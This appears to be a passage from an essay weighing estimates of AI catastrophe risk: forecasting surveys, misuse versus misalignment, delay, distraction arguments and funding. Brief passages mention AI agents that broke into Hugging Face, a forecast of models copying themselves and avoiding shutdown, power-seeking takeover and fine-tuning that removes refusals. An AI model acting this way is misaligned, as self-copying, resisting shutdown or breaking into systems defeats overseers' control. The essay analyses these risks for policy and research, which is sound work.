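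So "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance" is a poor description of people who mostly disagree with one another. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. The median is better for describing what a typical researcher thinks, because one extreme answer can't move it. A government that thought every respondent equally likely to be right should use the mean, since it would have to account for the chance that the pessimists are right.

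Self-selection can shift such numbers a lot. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same question and averaged 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend an event about AI and extinction are presumably more worried than most. The slightly different wording and the considerable advances in AI between the two surveys may also explain some of the gap. The survey of researchers is less prone to self-selection because invitations went to people who had published at leading AI conferences, but only about 15% of them took part.

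### Estimates that separate misuse from loss of control

Most of these estimates don't separate misuse of AI from autonomous superintelligence. The question for AI researchers covers both a terrorist with an AI-designed virus and a superintelligence with its own aims. The tournament had separate questions about AI and engineered pathogens, but an AI-designed virus could reasonably count under both. Ord comes closer to separating the two dangers, since his 1 in 10 is for unaligned AI. A terrorist's AI-designed virus would fall under his estimate for engineered pandemics, which also covers viruses made without AI.

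Rosenberg and colleagues did ask the question directly. They had each side estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100 through three separate routes.

| Route to extinction | Worried side (median) | Skeptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause it | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |

The worried group thought AI acting intentionally was 24 times as likely as human misuse to cause extinction. The skeptics thought misuse was slightly more likely, at 0.03% compared with 0.02%, but that difference is too small to mean much in a group of 11. The two groups' estimates differed by a factor of about 17 for misuse and 600 for AI that intends to kill everyone, so nearly all of their disagreement was about autonomous AI.

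The skeptics were more pessimistic than the worried side about one outcome, a large fall in human well-being by 2100 caused by misuse. They put the chance at 4%, while the worried side put it at 2%. Somebody can therefore think AI extinction is close to impossible and still think people could do great harm with AI.

The 2025 panel covers the near future and uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe. Its specialists gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, and misalignment about 17%, if companies and governments carry on as they are. With practical, affordable precautions, the figures fell to 12% and 9%. The difference between the two dangers is well within the margin of error, and the groups who rated them were partly different. A third category, dangerous capabilities, got 21.5%, but it mixes misuse with misalignment and accidents.

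In forecasts that try to separate the two, misuse is as likely as misalignment, or slightly more likely, to cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Forecasters disagree about which is more likely to cause extinction. This fits the earlier arguments about biology and superintelligence, since a terrorist could cause a terrible epidemic much more easily than he could kill everyone.

Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 language models and asked for the most likely cause. The median answer was 10%, and 88% of the answers gave loss of control as the cause, while hardly any gave malicious use. This is weak evidence about the danger, because the models learned from what people have written about AI. Almost a fifth of the explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasters, so treating the models' answers as independent evidence would count some of the same people's opinions twice.

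### The forecasters' record

Superforecasters earned the name on questions that resolved within about two years, mostly in politics and economics. Nobody has a track record on questions about the year 2100. By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four tests, the superforecasters had given what actually happened an average probability of 9.7%, compared with the experts' 24.6%. For example, the superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. But all four tests depend on the same rapid improvement in language models, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four.

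Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple program that predicted no change. The group medians did much better than individuals, which is a reason to prefer them to any one person's estimate, including Hubinger's and Ord's.

The Institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters had different views about the long-run dangers, and found no connection, so comparing track records doesn't settle the dispute. There is little reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their reputation, or to trust the experts' 3% just because the superforecasters were wrong about AI.

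That mistake matters if their low figure depended on slow progress. The organizers tested this after the tournament by asking participants to assume that AI could cheaply replace all human labor by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures are lower than in the table because not everyone answered the later survey.) A superforecaster who now expects such AI soon should therefore have raised the estimate about fourfold, but would still be well below the experts, because most of the gap comes from what the two groups think advanced AI would do.

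Newer panels may also underestimate how fast AI advances. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famously hard questions in mathematics. By the end of 2026 OpenAI had announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. An early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast, but the median expert evidently expected it to take longer.

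### Who took part, and how the question sounded

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organizers looked for experts partly through groups that study existential risk, so the experts' estimates of 12% and 3% may be higher than those a random sample of AI researchers would give. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

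There is even less forecasting data on engineered diseases. The organizers kept those questions out of the discussions because participants might have written down dangerous ideas, and asked them only in surveys before and after. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results with the Institute, reports that seven biology experts answered the final survey. They put the chance of extinction from pathogens of all kinds at about 1%, more than 80 times the superforecasters' figure.

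She also found that the experts expected many more deaths from disease than the superforecasters did, even though the two groups gave similar answers about specific ways an outbreak could start, such as a laboratory leak or a state using a biological weapon. Either some people's totals didn't follow from their reasoning, or the experts had another cause in mind. Williams suggests this could be an AI releasing a pathogen.

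In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander reports a complaint by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI. McCluskey noticed nobody with real machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament. The organizers had spread the debate over 59 questions, and many superforecasters assumed that recent AI progress was hype. If he is right, participants failed to agree partly because they didn't discuss AI in enough depth.

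The later debate among 22 people met some of that complaint. It lasted eight weeks and dealt only with AI, and each side could summarize the other's case well by the end. The skeptics moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried side from 25% to 20%, often for reasons unrelated to the debate. (The organizers picked people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap says nothing about opinion in general.)

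The strongest evidence against trusting these estimates is how much the wording of the question changed the public's answers. When the Institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds instead, and gave different examples of rare events, the median was about 1 in 15 million. Few people have a settled belief consistent with both answers. One of the Institute's staff thought wording would sway practiced forecasters much less, which is plausible, but the tournament did not test this. Even an effect a hundredth as large would outweigh most of the disagreements between the groups.

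### Where the first guess comes from

Forecasters have centuries of natural epidemics to learn from. Most teams in the tournament started from a yearly chance of about 0.3% that a disease kills 1% of humanity, which gives more than 20% by 2100. They then lowered that estimate because medicine has improved. The superforecasters ended at 4% and the experts at 8%, only twice as high.

There is no such list for AI, so people have to choose what to compare it to. In the 2023 debate, the skeptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried side started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Both observations are true, but they lead to very different probabilities before anyone considers the evidence about AI itself.

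A rule of thumb from Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. If something has never happened in *n* tries, the rule puts the chance that it happens on the next try at 1 in *n* + 2. If AI belongs with ten inventions as sweeping as electricity, none of which ended humanity, the rule gives a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, that AI will. If it belongs with a thousand ordinary inventions, the chance is about 0.1%. Neither group includes anything that makes its own plans, which is the property people worry about.

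Some comparisons are still better than others. Comparing AI with steam engines leaves out the reasons for concern, while the mammoth comparison ignores that people are building AI and can test it, sell it or switch it off. As evidence about actual systems accumulates, the first guess should matter less. But the incidents of 2026 were small and everyone survived them, so nobody could justify raising an estimate from 0.1% to 10% on those incidents by arithmetic alone.

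Timing explains another large part of the gap. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried side expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450. The skeptics thought robots would lag behind, some important tasks would still need people, and adoption would be slow. The worried side put the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. If the recent forecasts of superhuman AI before 2030 are right, the skeptics have less reason to expect centuries of delay.

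### Reasons to use the numbers anyway

There is still reason to give a probability for AI catastrophe, because policy decisions imply one anyway. A government that spends nothing on the danger is behaving as if the probability were very low, and one that halted AI research would be behaving as if it were high. Without numbers, both could call the risk "small but serious" and never discover that their estimates differed by a factor of a hundred.

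Even the low estimates are high enough to matter. The skeptics' 0.12% by 2100 comes to about 1 in 64,000 a year. That is higher than the 1 in 80,000 at which Hazard C, in the earlier example, matched the expected deaths from a disease that kills 100,000 people every year. One skeptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

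The tournament's participants also agreed about money more than their forecasts would suggest. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to spend an extra $10,000 or assign 100 more researchers. But when the superforecasters imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers, they put nuclear war first and AI second. Apparently they thought AI was more neglected than nuclear war but deserved less in total.

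Forecasters can also use numbers to say in advance what would change their minds. One question in the 2023 debate was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance, and would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did only part of this, but the break-in is the sort of real demonstration that the skeptics said they found more convincing than theory.

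Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to that question would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant. For each group, the most informative question that will be settled by 2030 was whether people that group already trusted would change their minds.

A more promising approach is to ask about one piece of the argument at a time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a newer panel estimates the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, from any source and directly from AI. The panel answers many of its questions assuming a particular pace of AI progress, so two people who disagree about how fast AI will improve can find out whether they also disagree about how dangerous it would be. Asking separately about obedient and disobedient AI, as only the small 2023 study did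 for extinction, would similarly isolate the disagreement over misuse.

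## How the dangers feed one another, and what a ranking is for

Estimating each danger separately makes it easier to see what people disagree about, but it can mislead, because a change in one danger often changes another. AI can make a nuclear war or an epidemic more likely, and some of the work that makes AI obedient also makes it more useful to a murderer.

### AI as a risk factor

Even if a war between great powers never went nuclear, and so didn't threaten humanity's survival, it would push the countries involved towards nuclear and biological weapons. Toby Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one, whether or not it is an existential risk itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI was already a risk factor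 before ChatGPT came out, and that it can be one without anybody building an AI as capable as a person.

They describe several links between the dangers. Rivalry over AI raises tension between nuclear states. It also tempts developers to skimp on safety, which makes misaligned AI more likely later. Social media algorithms help spread false claims, many of which were about vaccines during Covid. In a deadlier epidemic, survival could depend on whether people trusted the authorities enough to isolate, wear masks and get vaccinated. AI surveillance could help a repressive government last. They expect AI to have no significant effect on the dangers from asteroids and volcanoes, apart from the general damage to politics.

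Some of these routes are much weaker than others. For climate change, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training one language model emitted 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year, so even thousands of such models would hardly matter, although training runs have since become far larger. Their work shows that AI could contribute to a catastrophe that people wouldn't attribute to AI. It can't show whether AI raises the total risk, because they don't estimate the size of any of the effects and deliberately say little about AI's benefits.

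Other crises can also affect the risks from AI. McAleese (2022) suggests in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a war or a severe climate crisis could make governments less willing to cooperate over AI and desperate enough to try dangerous technology.

These connections make it hard to divide the risk among its causes. Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1 in 1,000 without AI and 1.5 in 1,000 with it. Abolishing nuclear weapons would remove all of the 1.5, and undoing AI's influence would remove 0.5. A list can correctly give nuclear weapons 1.5 and AI 0.5, but the two entries shouldn't be added together. Their sum is 2, which is more than the whole risk because it counts AI's 0.5 twice.

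### When obedience is the danger

The link between misuse and misalignment is more awkward, because progress against one may make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, make this argument about future AI agents that are better than people at virtually all mental work:

1. If such a system is misaligned, it will probably try to take power, because power helps with almost any aim.
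2. Developers therefore align it, so that it tries to do what they or their users want.
3. Some people want terrible things, and a system able to overpower humanity could do those things for them.
4. Nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that doesn't reliably follow instructions, and alignment is what makes it reliable.
5. Alignment therefore makes a takeover by AI less likely and a catastrophic misuse of AI more likely.

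They point out that the conclusion does not follow from the meaning of "aligned" alone. A system that served the interests of everyone who matters morally would leave its owner nobody to turn it against. But people can reuse the training methods. In one common method, people compare a model's answers and the training strengthens whatever kind they prefer, whether polite refusals or working recipes for poison. Anthropic's researchers developed a version in which an AI supplies most of the feedback, and acknowledged in 2022 that this version makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". A little extra training can also remove a model's refusals and leave its skills intact.

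Partly successful alignment could be the worst outcome, because the system would follow instructions well enough to carry out a plan but wouldn't refuse harmful ones reliably enough to stop anyone. Even corrigibility, a common goal of safety research that means a system lets people correct it, has this problem, since a thief could also change the system's behavior.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some approaches might escape the trade-off.

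| Approach | Why it might not help a misuser | Catch |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness: keep a model's behavior stable when it meets strange or hostile inputs | It makes jailbreaks harder | A model with bad aims would keep those too |
| Control: monitor and restrict a model on the assumption that it may be hostile | It doesn't make the model more obedient | It is hard to do without other drawbacks |
| Closed-ended goals: "have fun tonight" instead of "maximize pleasure" | It lowers the danger of a takeover by limiting the aim, without giving anyone finer control | Nobody has confirmed that it works in complex settings |
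| Inclusive alignment: serve everyone's interests, not just the owner's | The owner can't easily turn the system on other people | Somebody with enough access can retrain it |

The trade-off is real, but how much of it to blame on safety research depends on what would happen without that research. Companies would still train their models to follow instructions, because customers pay for that. Much of the danger of misuse would therefore exist anyway, and safety researchers add less to it than the argument suggests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want papers on alignment to include a short assessment of how somebody could misuse the method, but they don't recommend giving up on alignment.

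### Safeguards against both dangers

Many measures that governments could take avoid the trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list slowing the race between developers, outside assessment of models before release, clear liability for harm, and rules that make companies check who their customers are. Monitoring also works against both dangers, as Ngo argued. So does security, because protections that stop a spy from copying a model out of a company's computers also make it harder for the model to copy itself out.

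Publishing a model for anyone to download is an exception. This makes terrorism easier and coups harder. It also helps independent safety researchers, but makes it harder to ensure that people run the model safely.

A measure that moderately reduces both dangers can lower the total risk more than one that greatly reduces the larger danger. Suppose misuse and misalignment each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A new training method halves the risk from misalignment but raises the risk from misuse by a third, so the total falls from 2% to about 1.8%. Better security cuts each risk by a fifth, so the total falls to 1.6%. A government that ranked misalignment first and considered only that risk would choose the training method.

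### Yearly risks and one-time risks

Nuclear war could happen in any year. The chance in one year may be small, but the total chance grows for as long as nuclear weapons exist. Most of the danger from building the first superintelligence would come while it was being built or soon after, and a world that got through safely might never face that danger again. McAleese, following Bostrom, calls the first kind of danger a state risk and the second a step risk. Misuse of today's AI is closer to a state risk, since somebody could use a published model to attack people in any year.

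Delaying superintelligence would give researchers more time to make the transition to it safer. But the yearly risks would keep accumulating in the meantime, and a safe superintelligence might have ended them.

McAleese compared the two effects in 2022. He guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that research could bring this close to zero in about 50 years. Each year of delay would then remove about one percentage point of risk. For nuclear war he used Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 per century, or 0.001 percentage points a year. On these numbers, a year's delay removes 1,000 times as much risk as it adds from nuclear war. (McAleese writes "1%", which could also mean 1% of the existing risk. The first year would then remove half a point, still 500 times the nuclear figure.) Adding climate change, other environmental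 damage, natural pandemics, asteroids and volcanoes brings the yearly total to about 0.003 points.

The 50% is the least certain number, but the result holds even if that number changes a lot. The table starts from other estimates and keeps his assumption that the risk falls steadily to zero over 50 years.

| Starting risk | Percentage points removed by a year's delay | Compared with a year of nuclear risk | Compared with a year of all these yearly risks |
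|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (McAleese) | 1 | 1,000 times | About 300 times |
| 10% (Ord) | 0.2 | 200 times | About 60 times |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, extinction only) | 0.0076 | About 8 times | About twice |
| 0.12% (skeptics in the 2023 debate) | 0.0024 | About twice | About three-quarters |

Only the skeptics' figure makes delay look like a mistake, and then only just. But the comparison depends on several other assumptions.

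The value of a year's delay depends on researchers using it well and on everybody waiting. If researchers learn little until they have much stronger systems to study, an early delay achieves less than a late one. If one careful company stops and its rivals carry on, the world gets almost no extra time. McAleese also worries that computer chips would keep getting cheaper during a delay, so that more groups could afford to build a superintelligence at the end of it, including some without the money for a safety team.

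Among the other one-time risks, Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance this century, and two groups of other dangers from human activity 1 in 30 and 1 in 50. Together these come to about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and delay is still better on Ord's figures. If most of the risk fell within the next ten years, it would be about 0.8 points a year, four times what the delay removes. It could then be worth hurrying to build a safe superintelligence before those dangers struck. However, AI is one of the things that could make engineered pandemics more likely, so slowing it down might also postpone some of that danger.

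The comparison also counts only existential catastrophes, but about 60 million people die every year from all causes. If a safe superintelligence would quickly prevent most of those deaths, which is a very large "if", delaying it by a year could result in tens of millions of deaths. On McAleese's figures, the delay would cut existential risk by one percentage point, which would save 80 million of the eight billion people now alive in expectation, so waiting would still be slightly better for them. A cut of 0.2 points would save only 16 million. Someone who cares mainly about future generations should therefore be much more willing to wait than someone who cares only about people now alive.

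### The charge of distraction

Some critics think that even discussing superintelligence does harm, because it takes attention from more immediate problems. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make this case most fully in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many risks, and people copy one another in deciding what to worry about. If extinction by AI becomes a global priority, they argue, less effort will be left for surveillance, disinformation, workers' livelihoods and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments, as well as for climate change and nuclear war. They don't want research on existential risk to stop, but they compare it to asteroid defense, which they think deserves some money but shouldn't be a major global priority.

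Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a "rogue human" with an AI's help will probably be able to cause any harm people fear from a rogue AI long before a rogue AI could. They also distrust the companies that signed the Statement on AI Risk, because rules against future rogue systems could entrench today's leading companies.

The usual reply is that several dangers can be real at once. *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book predicting human extinction, accepts that nuclear war and bioterrorism are real threats. According to the page, superintelligence stands out because people are spending so much money to bring it about, while investors don't put tens of billions of dollars into making superviruses.

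That explains why the danger might grow quickly, but it doesn't answer the point about finite attention. The bigger problem with the asteroid comparison is the difference in probability. McAleese, using Ord's figures, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid at about 1 in a million per century, and Ord's figure for AI is 100,000 times higher. Richards and colleagues would reject the AI figure, but then their case depends mostly on AI extinction being very unlikely, and finite attention adds little to it. Lazar and colleagues' point about urgency is also dated. They assumed that runaway AI was a long way off and would take a major scientific advance, but some forecasters now expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

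*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds gaps in each step of the argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. The talk may not have caused the hype and investment around AI, for instance, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk did add to the hype, anyone making the argument would still have to show that the hype drew attention away from present harms.

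Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge on ordinary people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and others read about benefits. A control group read nothing. In the first and third experiments, people then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

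Reading about extinction raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but it did not reliably lower their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, these readers rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. The only result in the critics' favor came from the second experiment, where readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

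This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one danger makes readers worry less about another. It is much weaker evidence about how parliaments and foundations set priorities, because the participants read a few headlines once and had no budget to divide. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the same reservation about funding and regulation.

After the warnings of 2023, governments and foundations varied in how much attention they gave to present harms and to extreme dangers. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities, and ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on present harms. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks were mainly about extreme dangers.

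Talk of extinction may not hold enough of the public's attention to crowd anything out. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk mobilized people least in every demographic group, and messages about risks to jobs and children mobilized them most. About 10,000 people surveyed in five countries also ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. The researchers include campaigners who want people to demand regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. Their results predate the warnings of autumn 2026, which reached a far larger audience.

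### Where the next dollar should go

The dispute over attention is partly about budgets, which should depend on more than the size of a danger. It also matters how much extra effort would reduce the danger. Existing effort matters too, because the first people to work on a problem usually do the easiest and most useful things.

Suppose one danger causes a million expected deaths a year and already gets $10 billion. Another $10 million reduces it by one part in a million, which saves one life a year. A second danger causes 50,000 expected deaths a year and gets $20 million. Another $10 million reduces that one by 1%, which saves 500 lives a year. The first danger is 20 times as large, but the next $10 million saves 500 times as many lives if it is spent on the second. Low funding alone doesn't show that more money would help, though, because a problem may get little money for the good reason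 that nobody knows what to do about it.

Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. The funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are rough because some money passes through two funders, and the $1 billion expected from the largest funder in 2026 covers every kind of catastrophic risk. They also exclude spending by governments and spending on AI companies' own staff. Much of this money also helps counter misuse. The OpenAI Foundation, which expected to give $250 million, lists defenses against biological and cyber threats among its aims. Still, no more than about 2% of AI publications are on safety, according to estimates that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite.

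Foundations gave only tens of millions of dollars a year to reducing nuclear risk in the early 2020s, and the largest of these funders, the MacArthur Foundation, then left the field. By contrast, the world invests close to $2 trillion a year in clean energy and other climate measures, though much of this is ordinary commercial investment in things like solar farms and electric cars.

Suppose that doubling the money spent on any danger always removes the same fraction of it. If nuclear work gets $50 million a year and AI safety gets $1.85 billion, doubling the AI safety budget costs 37 times as much. Under this simple rule, AI would have to be at least 37 times as dangerous as nuclear war to justify giving a donor's next dollar to AI safety instead of nuclear work.

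| Whose estimate | How many times as dangerous AI is as nuclear war | Next dollar goes to |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, expected deaths | 1.2 | Nuclear risk |
| AI and nuclear experts in the tournament, expected deaths | 3 | Nuclear risk |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 5 | Nuclear risk |
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 100 | AI |
| Hubinger on AI, superforecasters on nuclear war, expected deaths | About 170 | AI |

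So a donor could agree with the tournament's experts that AI is the larger danger and still give the next dollar to nuclear risk. In 2022 the superforecasters ranked AI first for an extra $10,000, apparently because it was neglected, but that reason has weakened as funding has grown.

The rule is crude because it ignores what governments spend on diplomacy and arms control. An extra million dollars may also do less to change a nuclear power's policy than to improve the safety of a new technology. A donor who thinks doubling the funding would do five times as much for AI safety as for nuclear risk would only have to believe that AI is about seven times as dangerous.

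Even experts rank AI risks differently depending on the question. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to pick three worries from a list of 24 AI risks, the top choice was weapons and cyberattacks, but only 27% of the experts chose it. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came eighth in that vote and 20th when specialists rated severity.

A ranking by size is most useful when a measure lowers one danger and raises another. Whoever decides whether to publish a powerful model has to weigh the risk of helping terrorists against the risk of concentrating power by withholding it, and needs some idea of which is worse. The ranking makes little difference to the case for better security at AI companies, which helps against both thieves and runaway models.
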